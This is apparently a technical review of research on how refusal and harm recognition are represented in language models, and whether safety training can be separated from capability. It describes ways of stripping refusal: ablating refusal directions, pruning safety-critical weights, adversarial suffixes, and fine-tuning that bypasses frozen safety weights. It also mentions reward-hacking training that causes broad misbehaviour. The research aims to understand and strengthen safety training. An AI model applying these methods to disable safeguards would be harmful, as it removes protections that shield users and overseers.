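This causal evidence is stronger in some models than in others. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that used a matched strength and a random direction as a control.

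There is broader evidence that harmfulness can be read from a model's activations even when the model doesn't refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) separated harmful from harmless requests with a linear direction in 12 models, including base models and versions with refusal removed. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested a model that repeats one block of layers. With one pass through the block instead of four, the model kept 96% of its harm detection but only 16% of the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

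A similar split could explain why some models refuse less reliably in some languages than in others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which the harm signal was strongest in the middle layers. In those layers, a classifier could identify the language of a prompt only 40% of the time, compared with 99.6% near the start. The change in activations that accompanied refusal appeared in later layers and was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The model could therefore detect harm in a similar way in every language and still fail to refuse in some of them.

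A harm signal that persists when a model doesn't refuse is useful for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify requests that persuade a model not to refuse, and reached 75% accuracy in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. The signal also survived fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports better safety with no loss of general capability.

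### Moral knowledge after removing refusal

Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether removing refusal damages a model's moral knowledge, by editing the weights of three models so that they could no longer write along the refusal direction. New classifiers trained on the edited models' activations identified moral content with 100% accuracy, the same as before the edit. The models also answered 48 multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios.

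| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Moral judgement accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 75.0% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 87.5% → 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% → 47.5% | 75.0% → 60.4% |

The perfect classifier scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a score at the ceiling can hide a partial loss and a newly trained classifier can find information that the model no longer uses. The moral scenarios are a better test because the model has to apply what it knows. Removing the refusal direction changed OLMo and Qwen no more than removing random directions did. Llama, however, got seven more questions wrong, while removing random directions left its accuracy at about 74.7%. With the edit at half strength, Llama already got four more wrong, although it still refused 90% of harmful requests. Llama's moral judgement therefore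 seems to depend partly on the refusal direction.

A second experiment suggests why. Reblitz-Richardson found a moral subspace from the differences between activations on morally loaded and neutral text, then took pairs of similar requests with different moral content and copied activations from one request's run into the other's. In OLMo, copying only the part in a 16-dimensional moral subspace reproduced 66% of the full copy's effect on the moral judgement signal but only 24% of its effect on the refusal signal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%, so its refusals appear to draw on much the same moral content as its judgements.

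OLMo's gap is less certain. It narrowed to 53% versus 43% when the experiment copied activations at the same depth as in Llama, and the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap included zero. The models also differ in architecture, size and training, so this comparison can't show what makes Llama's refusal harder to separate.

In OLMo, moral knowledge and refusal also developed differently during training. The moral direction formed during pre-training and then rotated by about 40 degrees during the first stage of later training. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model. Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already respond along the chat model's refusal direction can still be true, because even with a cosine of 0.155, harmful requests would have higher values along that direction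 than harmless ones.

### Measuring side effects with a decision subspace

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from geometry when changing one behaviour will change another. They studied six chat models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Their main dataset had 100 requests for each of five kinds of refusal: harmful acts, copyrighted material, sexual content, deception and breaches of policy.

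The researchers gave the model each request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly, and subtracted one activation from the other to get a difference vector. The behaviour subspace for each kind of refusal is spanned by the two directions along which these vectors varied most. The researchers subtracted the average difference before finding these directions, so a behaviour subspace captures how requests differ from one another, whereas Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction is an average difference.

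Two kinds of refusal could have similar difference vectors only because both involve the same choice between refusing and complying. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5), where the third entry represents that choice. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, but without the third entry the vectors are orthogonal.

To find this shared part in a real model, Sharma and colleagues measured a decision margin for each request:

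μ = log P(refuse) − log P(comply)

They pooled the difference vectors from all five kinds of refusal, computed the main directions of variation, and chose the two that correlated most strongly with μ. These two directions span the decision subspace. If they are the columns of a matrix V, and the difference vectors are the rows of Δ, then

Δ⊥ = Δ(I − VVᵀ)

removes the decision component, just as directional ablation removes a component along one direction. The researchers then recomputed the behaviour subspaces from Δ⊥ and measured their overlap with the score from the first section.

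In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67. But the overlap rose slightly in Gemma 2 9B (from 0.25 to 0.27) and Mistral 7B (from 0.30 to 0.33), so the shared decision signal had not been inflating it in those two models. All these scores are far above the value of about 0.0005 expected for random subspaces of the same size.

To measure side effects, the researchers removed one behaviour subspace from the activations and recorded how the decision margin changed on requests of another kind. They used the original subspaces for this step, so the intervention could also remove part of the decision signal. It changed the margin 147 to 319 times as much as removing random subspaces did.

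### Why overlap did not predict the side effects

Overlap only weakly predicted the size of these effects. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama 3 8B, 0.21 in Mistral 7B and 0.16 in Gemma 2 9B, so even in Llama 3 8B overlap accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Among the larger models, the relationship was positive in Llama and Gemma but not in Mistral.

Overlap also cannot explain the asymmetric effects, because it is the same whichever subspace comes first. In Gemma 2 9B, the subspaces for policy breaches and harmful requests had an overlap of 0.22. Removing the policy-breach subspace lowered the margin on harmful requests by 6.71 log-probability units, which divides the odds of "refuse" over "comply" by about 820. Removing the harmful-request subspace lowered the margin on policy breaches by only 0.21, which divides the odds by about 1.2.

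A toy model whose activations have two entries can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose the decision margin is 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 5. Behaviour A uses the direction (1, 0) and has a typical activation of (2, 0). Behaviour B uses the direction (0.6, 0.8) and has a typical activation of (1.2, 1.6). The overlap is 0.6² = 0.36, whether measured from A to B or from B to A.

remove A's direction from B: (1.2, 1.6) → (0, 1.6), margin 5 → 0.2

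remove B's direction from A: (2, 0) → (1.28, −0.96), margin 13 → 13

The margin changes strongly along A's direction but not at all along B's direction, (0.6, 0.8), because the two terms cancel there. Overlap measures only the angle between the behaviours, not how strongly the decision responds to each of them.

Sharma and colleagues propose a similar explanation for real models: removing a behaviour subspace has larger effects if that subspace is closer to the decision subspace. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, with changes in log-probability units. A negative change means that refusal became less likely.

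| Subspace removed | Change on its own requests | Changes on the other four kinds | Smallest angle to the decision subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy breaches | −8.17 | −6.71 to −8.73 | 49° |
| Deception | −7.86 | −6.99 to −7.86 | 75° |
| Harmful acts | −0.47 | −0.21 to −0.34 | 57° |
| Sexual content | +0.98 | +0.31 to +1.31 | 80° |
| Copyright | +3.84 | +2.85 to +3.44 | 37° |

These angles do not support the explanation well. The deception subspace is far from the decision subspace but has one of the largest effects. The copyright subspace is the closest but has a smaller effect, in the opposite direction. Across all layers, strong effects occurred mainly where overlap was high and the angle was small. But this pattern was weaker in Mistral, and in one analysis of the larger models, bigger angles went with bigger effects.

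The changes within each row of the table are similar, so they depend mostly on which subspace the researchers removed and very little on the kind of request. This looks more like a general shift towards or away from refusal than a specific link between two behaviours. It also helps explain why overlap, which is a property of a pair, predicted so little. Removing the subspace for harmful acts barely changed the margin even on harmful requests, so the difference between 6.71 and 0.21 largely reflects how strong each intervention was. The margin also measures only a choice between two words, not whether the model went on to help.

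### Sycophancy, toxicity and character

Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis for sycophancy in the three smaller models, comparing five topics. In Gemma 2 9B, the subspaces for mathematics and science had an overlap of 0.84, the highest of any pair. Removing the mathematics subspace lowered the sycophancy margin on science questions by 3.15, but removing the science subspace raised the margin on mathematics questions by 0.25. Sycophancy therefore shows the same kind of asymmetry, although the experiment did not test whether sycophancy and refusal affect each other.

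Siu and colleagues made comparisons across different behaviours. Besides suppressing refusal, they steered models to reduce hallucination or bias, and measured the effects on everything else. One of their bias tests covers toxicity, by asking models whether they agree with toxic statements about demographic groups. They define entanglement as the typical size of the unintended changes:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

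Because the changes are squared, an unintended improvement counts as much as an equal loss. Every steering method tested produced substantial entanglement. Social behaviours, which include sycophancy and encouraging users to keep talking, worsened by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal reduced moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Political views and hallucination have no obvious connection, so one can't predict such side effects just from what the behaviours have in common.

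Researchers also compute directions for character traits, often called persona vectors, by subtracting averages, as they do for refusal. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists traits such as sycophancy and evil, defined as a malicious desire to harm and manipulate people. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two were not simply opposites.

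Adding the compliant direction nevertheless eliminated almost all refusals in Llama and more than half in Qwen. This did not always make the models helpful, since more than half of Llama's responses were degenerate (mostly incoherent text).

Zhong and Li then removed the activations' component along the persona direction, and refusal returned. Removing a random direction did not restore it. But their most successful test removed the component immediately after adding it, which largely undoes the original intervention. Removing it slightly later, which is a fairer test, still restored Llama's refusal rate to 86%, compared with 97% before any intervention. Persona and refusal are therefore causally linked in these models despite being nearly orthogonal.

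Training models on narrow tasks can make them misbehave broadly, as Betley and colleagues found in work published in *Nature* in January 2026. Sharma and colleagues cite this finding and a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, in which training models to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks led to other misbehaviour.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that training a model to accept one kind of harmful request may weaken a refusal signal that many topics share. In their experiments, refusal directions were fairly consistent across topics, while harmfulness directions varied more, but they did not test this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the spread of harmful behaviour to features that represent character. Under either explanation, a developer could not count on changing one safety behaviour without changing others, even if none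 of them were tied to mathematical or coding ability.

### Which behaviours have researchers compared with capability?

Of these behaviours, refusal of harmful requests has by far the most evidence on whether it can be separated from capability. Siu and colleagues also ran reasoning tests after steering against hallucination and bias. Most of the other experiments compared safety behaviours only with each other. Sharma and colleagues compared different kinds of refusal and, separately, sycophancy on different topics, but ran no capability benchmarks. Reblitz-Richardson compared refusal with moral judgement, and Zhong and Li compared it with persona, checking coherence but not mathematics or factual knowledge.

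The evidence on harm recognition mostly shows that it can remain when refusal disappears, not whether a model would keep its capability without it.

Refusing to answer for lack of knowledge is easier to compare with capability, because the test questions have correct answers. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3 1.7B on 784 factual questions, of which it answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly and declined to answer 147. Pushing the model's activations away from refusal turned most of the refusals into confident wrong answers but left the originally correct answers intact. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would barely register this change, although the model would now mislead users on questions it had previously declined to answer.

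## Does safety training change the same weights that capability uses?

Most of the experiments so far changed a model's activations while it was running, but safety training changes its weights. Three studies seem to disagree about how. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, isolated a small share of the weights whose removal ended most refusals with little loss of capability. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found that safety training adds outputs that the earlier weights could not produce, mainly in response to unsafe requests. But Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions in which training changes the weights and found none specific to safety.

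### Removing what only safety needs

Wei and colleagues studied the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. They scored each weight twice, once for its importance to refusals of harmful requests and once for its importance to answers to ordinary ones. One of their scores is

importance of w = |w × ∂loss/∂w|

which estimates how much the model's error would change if someone set that weight to zero.

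The 7B model averaged 58% on six benchmarks of reading, common sense and science. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores, refusals disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 35%. Guessing would score 37.5%, because three benchmarks offer two answers per question and three offer four. The weights that matter most for refusal are therefore also needed for these other tasks.

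The researchers then kept only the safety weights that did not also score highly for ordinary answers. They applied the same idea to ranks, which are pieces of a weight matrix that each write along a single output direction. Here they used a projection, which keeps only the part of safety that is orthogonal to capability. Suppose that a layer has three outputs, that ordinary tasks use the first two, and that refusal depends on the output direction s = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Subtracting the part that ordinary tasks use leaves

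(0.6, 0, 0.8) − (0.6, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 0.8)

Deleting the layer's output along this remainder cannot change the first two outputs, so the method will always find something that can be removed with little loss of capability. The remainder also doesn't measure how much safety and capability have in common. In this example they share 36% of the squared length of s. If s had been (0.96, 0, 0.28), they would have shared 92%, and the remainder would still have pointed the same way.

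| Removed from Llama 2 7B | Harmful requests not refused | Mean accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 58% |
| 0.9% of weights | 6% | 58% |
| 2.1% of weights | 70% | 53% |
| 2.4% of weights | 92% | 51% |
| Under 2.5% of ranks | 71% | 58% |

Wei and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in harmful compliance from 0 to over 90% with little loss of capability. For plain requests, this understates the loss. Accuracy fell from 58% to 51%, which is about a third of the model's accuracy above guessing. Removing weights at random also reduced accuracy to below 50%, but only after about 10% of them were removed, so the selected weights did contribute to capability. In the 7B model, removing ranks reduced accuracy less than removing weights did. In the 13B model, the rank removals that kept accuracy at 60–62% left most refusals of plain requests intact, and one that eliminated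 91% of refusals reduced accuracy to 52%.

The claim holds up better for requests that come with an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to prevent refusal. The 13B model originally refused all of these. After the researchers removed less than 1% of its weights, it failed to refuse 82–92% of them, and its accuracy was 60%. A small removal can therefore leave a model that still refuses plain requests but rarely refuses those with a suffix. But the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may have been useless or incoherent.

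They also tested whether refusal depends on the parts of the model that carry the most information about harm. Around half of the attention heads in the 7B model could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of accuracy, removing the most informative heads ended fewer refusals than removing the selected weights. As with refusal directions, many more parts of the model carry information about harm than control refusal.

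### Does the region depend on the examples?

If safety has its own region of weights, different sets of harmful requests should lead researchers to the same region. Li, Su and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) for four published methods for finding the region, including Wei's. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests and divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in any of them. A score of 1 would mean the ten regions were identical.

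Most scores fell between 0.28 and 0.72, and they dropped further when the researchers removed the components that also mattered for ordinary requests. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the score for one version of Wei's method fell from 0.29 to 0.18. The safety-only part, which Wei and colleagues were looking for, is therefore less stable than the whole region. For one of the four methods, Li and colleagues could not identify a consistent region.

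However, a score across ten regions is a harsh test. Suppose that 69% of each region is a core common to all ten, and that the other 31% appears in no other region. The score is then

0.69 / (0.69 + 10 × 0.31) ≈ 0.18

A score of 0.18 is compatible with regions that are mostly the same, whereas ten random selections of 5% of the weights would have almost nothing in common. The results rule out a single sharply bounded region but are consistent with a stable core whose edges depend on the data.

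The choice of examples affects the results. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source, and adding the tenth, which differed slightly in content, reduced one method's score by 23.7%. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, Wei's method found more similar regions for more similar topics, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. So part of what the method finds is probably specific to the topic rather than to refusal in general.

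### Freezing the safety weights

If a region of the weights controls refusal, refusal could be defended by freezing that region while someone fine-tunes the model. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They fine-tuned the model on small numbers of ordinary instructions, a process that weakens refusal even though the examples are harmless. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model then failed to refuse.

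| Weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped preserve refusal after fine-tuning on 10 examples but made almost no difference after 50, even with two thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. The toy safety component failed in the same way when fine-tuning changed an earlier layer. Freezing a region may therefore fail to preserve refusal even if refusal depends on that region.

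Other attempts to freeze safety regions have produced mixed results. Li and colleagues cite two teams who reported that freezing the regions they had identified did preserve refusal. One of these teams had developed a method that failed to identify a consistent region when Li and colleagues used it. Ponkshe and colleagues cite an experiment by Poppi and colleagues in which freezing failed. The teams defined their regions differently, as single weights, rows and columns of matrices, or whole layers, so the results may not conflict directly.

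### Writing outputs that the old weights could not produce

Wei and colleagues studied models that had already been safety-trained, so they could not see what that training had changed. Jain and colleagues trained small models from scratch and compared the weights before and after safety training. Each model had about three million weights and learned an artificial language. Every input in that language paired a task with something to perform it on, much as a request might pair "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb", and only certain pairs counted as unsafe.

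Safety training taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with one fixed token and to follow all other instructions as before. With all three training methods, at both learning rates tested, the model still followed safe instructions with at least 98.6% accuracy, so there was almost no alignment tax on these simple tasks.

To describe the change in the weights, they used the left null space. Whereas the null space of a matrix W consists of inputs, its left null space contains the output directions that are orthogonal to everything W can produce. In symbols, u is in the left null space if uᵀW = 0. Suppose that the earlier weights compute

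Wx = (x₁, x₂, 0)

No input can make the third output anything but zero, so (0, 0, 1) lies in the left null space. Now let safety training add ΔWx = (0, 0, x₃):

ordinary request (2, 1, 0): output (2, 1, 0) before, (2, 1, 0) after

harmful request (2, 1, 3): output (2, 1, 0) before, (2, 1, 3) after

The old outputs are unchanged, and later layers can turn the new output into a refusal. But writing into the left null space is not enough to protect capability. An update of (0, 0, x₁) would also change only the third output, but it would do so on ordinary requests and might disturb any later layer that responds to that output. The update must also respond selectively to harmful inputs, as the null-space account predicted.

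Jain and colleagues found that, in their small models, the main output directions of the safety update lay largely in the left null space of the earlier weights. Unsafe inputs produced activations with large components along the update's main input directions, while the update had almost no effect on safe inputs.

The shape of the matrix explains some of the first result. The matrix the researchers mainly studied turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. Even a random output direction would have about three quarters of its squared length in the left null space. But the safety updates had a much larger share there than an update from further training on ordinary instructions did. The pattern also appeared in the next matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192. The shape of that matrix does not guarantee any left null space, although the researchers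 also counted directions that the matrix could produce only weakly as part of the null space.

Safety training also changed the small model's activations on unsafe inputs so that one direction accounted for nearly 62% of their variance, compared with 12% on safe inputs. This resembles the single refusal direction in chat models, but the training task encouraged it, because every unsafe input had the same correct answer. Real refusals differ in their wording and stated reasons, so training a chat model does less to encourage this concentration.

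The researchers also intervened directly, by adding the safety update to the earlier weights at different strengths:

W(α) = W + αΔW

Increasing α from 0 to 1 mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs. Increasing it beyond 1 made the weakest of the three training methods more resistant to disguised requests and preserved performance on safe ones. These results are better evidence for causal separability than the angles are, at least in a small model with a narrow set of tasks. Disguised requests usually get past safety training because their activations resemble those of safe requests, so the safety update has little effect on them.

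The evidence from Llama models is weaker. Meta did not release a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety, so Jain and colleagues had to compare the base model with the chat model, which differ in both kinds of training. The weight difference lay largely in the left null space of the base weights, but there was no baseline from ordinary training to compare it with. More usefully, they also compared activations and found that those on unsafe requests had moved further from the base model's activation space than those on safe requests. Both kinds of request passed through the same retrained weights, so general instruction training alone does not readily explain the gap.

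### Searching for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether the directions in which safety training changes the weights are useful only for safety. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion weights. For each model, they computed the alignment update, which is the difference in weights between the released chat model and its base version. They used the directions along which this update was largest as a candidate safety subspace. For two of the models, they built a second candidate by fine-tuning the base version on safe responses.

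In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the chat models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each new update that lay inside the candidate subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, this parallel projection should preserve what the models learned from the harmful answers and discard what they learned from the mathematics problems.

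The share of an update's squared size that fell inside the subspace grew steadily with the number of directions kept. This share was about the same for mathematical and harmful updates, and for random subspaces, but the effects on behaviour differed. The table shows the results of keeping half of the alignment update's directions, either the half along which the update was largest or a random half. Another language model rated the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5.

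| Model | Mathematics accuracy, chat model → fine-tuned | Largest half | Random half | Harmfulness, chat model → fine-tuned | Largest half | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
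| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.53 |

The largest directions preserved more of both changes than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions strongly affects the model, whether it teaches mathematics or harmful behaviour.

The effects were not quite equal, though. In Llama 2 7B, the largest half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for a random half. It preserved 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for a random half. Averaged over the five models, the largest half preserved 22 percentage points more of the rise in harmfulness than a random half did, and 14 points more of the gain in mathematics. The difference between the two effects may be noise, because the accuracies are rounded to 0.01, which is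 a tenth of the mathematics gain in Llama 2 7B. A modest link between these directions and safety is still possible.

The second experiment reversed the projection, removing the part of the update inside the candidate subspace and keeping only the part orthogonal to it. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers. In Llama 2 7B, this raised mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Both declined together when the projection was applied, whereas removing a safety-specific subspace would have reduced harmfulness and kept the mathematics gain. Removing the largest directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions but reduced the mathematics gain faster, so it worked less well as a safety filter.

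Neither experiment rules out a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights, so the third experiment compared the updates with each other, using the overlap score from the first section. Harmful fine-tuning and safety training push a model's behaviour in opposite directions, so if both acted through a safety subspace, their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with a mathematics update. The score ignores signs, so opposite changes along the same direction would count as full overlap.

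All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The mathematics and harmful updates usually overlapped most. Both started from the same chat model and went through similar training, which might partly explain their similarity. That explanation doesn't work for the models that the researchers fine-tuned on safe responses, where the mathematics and safety updates were the closest pair.

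The last experiment applied the overlap score to activations. The researchers ran 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful or toxic text, and found the main directions of each dataset's activations. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. Replacing the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset gave similar results.

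The overall pattern also held in a model that the researchers had trained for safety on preferences between responses, and when they applied the projections to one layer at a time. The projections did not make the models refuse harmless requests more often, so general over-refusal does not explain the changes in harmfulness.

### What the search could have missed

These results are good evidence against defences that filter an update through its main alignment directions. They are weaker evidence that safety and capability cannot be separated, partly because both projection experiments measured capability only by the mathematics that a model had just learned from fine-tuning. But the null-space account predicts that a safety component will leave alone the abilities that a model already has.

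Ponkshe and colleagues came closer to testing that prediction when they measured two Qwen models' MMLU scores after each projection of the mixed update. Harmfulness varied between about 1.5 and 1.9 across projections, but MMLU stayed at roughly 61–62% in one model and 64–65% in the other. They ran this check to show that the harmfulness scores did not reflect a general loss of ability. It also shows that safety behaviour can change in these models while existing knowledge, at least as MMLU measures it, stays the same.

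Mathematics is also a narrow measure of usefulness. A safety update might overlap more with abilities closer to its subject, such as medical advice, or less with others, such as translation. The largest models tested had seven billion weights, so the results may not extend to much larger ones, which have more dimensions available for separate functions.

In the Qwen models, harmfulness also changed too little for a sensitive test. Even after training only on harmful answers, they scored just 2.09 to 2.16 out of 5. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B, with no alignment training, scored 1.90, compared with 4.27 for base Llama 2 7B. Differences of a tenth of a point between projections are hard to interpret when the whole effect is only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

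The candidate subspaces may not have captured safety well either. The alignment update also teaches a model to follow instructions, and it raised mathematics accuracy in Llama 2 7B from 0.05 to 0.20, so its largest directions could easily reflect that learning. Fine-tuning on safe responses should have given a purer safety update, but it did little to make the models safe, so its main directions are a poor guide to where safety would lie. After this training, Llama 2 7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 1.74 for the released chat model.

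A more basic problem is that comparing dominant directions can miss a weak direction that decides the outcome. Suppose activations on all prompts have an average squared value of 100 along each of the same ten directions. Harmful prompts also have a value of 5 along an eleventh direction, where harmless prompts have 0. The eleventh direction then accounts for 25 of the 1,025 units of squared length on harmful prompts, or 2.4%. If researchers keep enough directions to cover 95% of the squared length, they will keep the same ten for both kinds of prompt and report an overlap of 1, even though a readout along the eleventh would separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

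Refusal in chat models fits this description, since ablating one direction can end most refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues accept such results but say their claim is about a stronger standard, a stable subspace that encodes safety alone and survives further training. A direction that controls refusal in one version of a model may not meet that standard. They also considered only linear subspaces of the weights and activations. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety is hard to isolate in those subspaces because each direction mixes several meanings, but becomes separable once a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into many more features.

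### How all three results can be true

The three studies measured different parts of what training changes. A single toy update can produce all of their results:

ΔWx = (3x₁, 2x₂, x₃)

Suppose the first two terms make the model follow instructions and the third carries a safety signal. The squared sizes of the terms are 9, 4 and 1, so the first two directions account for 93% of the update's total squared size. Studying the dominant directions, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, would therefore reveal general learning. Wei and colleagues first discarded the outputs that ordinary tasks use, which here would leave the third term, the one specific to safety.

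The third term is selective because it adds 0 for the ordinary request (2, 1, 0) and 3 for the harmful request (2, 1, 3), but the full update also changes the first two outputs on the ordinary request by 6 and 2, so it is not selective. Jain and colleagues compared responses to different inputs. Their small models could follow instructions before safety training began, so they could measure something close to the third term alone. Ponkshe's models learned to follow instructions and to be safe in the same update.

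On this reading, safety training does change weights that capability uses, and some of the weights most important to refusal are also essential to capability. But part of the change may have little effect except when a request is harmful. That part can control refusal even if it is a small share of the total change. Its exact location in the weights may depend on the examples researchers use to find it, as Li and colleagues found.

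The toy model shows only that the results are compatible, and real updates may not have this structure. A direct test would be to train a large model that can already follow instructions only for safety, then apply Ponkshe's projections to the resulting update. The test should also measure abilities the model had before safety training, not just mathematics it learns afterwards.

The result probably also depends on the training method. Ponkshe and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* compared this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original matrices fixed and trains a small, low-rank correction to them. For each matrix, it took the largest cosine between the main input directions of the safety update and those of the original weights. This was generally above 0.4 when all the weights could change, but typically below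 0.1 with LoRA. Among 1,000 random pairs of directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest cosine would be about 0.05, so the LoRA updates were not far from chance. At least some of the overlap between safety and capability therefore comes from the training method.

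## Can safety be trained without changing capability?

LoRA can keep a safety update nearly orthogonal to the main input directions of the original weights, but this does not guarantee that the model stays capable. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures the alignment tax as the drop in benchmark score after safety training. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 refusals lowered its MMLU score only from 71.1 to 70.0, but lowered its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, from 67.3 to 57.1. With LoRA, the IFEval score fell to 51.2, although that run also used a much higher learning rate. The starting model had already had some safety training, so these figures show the effect of adding more.

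*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the tax geometrically. It assumes that a model represents safety and capability linearly, and sets the tax rate equal to the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability subspace. If capability uses the first two of three dimensions, a safety direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) has a tax rate of 0.6² = 0.36. A training method could try to reduce this rate to zero by allowing only updates with no component in the capability subspace.

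### Projecting the safety gradient

In the null-space account, a safety update ΔW ideally gives zero on ordinary activations. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method that imposes this condition during training.

The researchers first run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the model. For each weight matrix W, they record the vectors that enter it and make them the columns of a matrix K. An update Δ to W with ΔK = 0 does not change W's output for any of these vectors.

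K has one column per token, which makes it very large, so they work with the smaller square matrix KKᵀ instead. The two have the same null space, because for any direction v

vᵀKKᵀv = |Kᵀv|²

The right-hand side is the sum of the inputs' squared values along v, so it is zero only if every input is zero along v. The eigenvectors of KKᵀ are orthogonal directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures how large the inputs are along it. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Niu and colleagues treat those up to 0.0005 as zero. A matrix P projects onto the directions with these eigenvalues.

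Safety training then proceeds by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a separate safety classifier scores them, and the algorithm makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This produces a safety gradient G for each weight matrix. Before changing the weights, NSPO multiplies G by P:

W ← W − ηGP

Here η is the step size. Because PK is close to zero, WK stays almost unchanged after each step and after all the steps combined. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. NSPO drops this penalty because it also pulls the model back towards the original's unsafe answers.

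### A three-dimensional example

Suppose that a layer's inputs have three uncorrelated entries, whose average squared values on general tasks are 9, 1 and 0.0001. These averages are the eigenvalues of the inputs' second-moment matrix, which is KKᵀ divided by the number of inputs. With a threshold of 0.0005, only the third direction counts as null, so the projection turns a gradient row of (4, 2, 3) into (0, 0, 3). For a step of size 1, the mean squared change in that row's output on general inputs is

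without projection: 4² × 9 + 2² × 1 + 3² × 0.0001 = 148.0009

with projection: 3² × 0.0001 = 0.0009

The second number is small but not zero. If many steps in the same direction made the update 100 times as long, the change would be 10,000 times as large, or 9. The threshold therefore limits the leakage per unit of weight change but not the total leakage.

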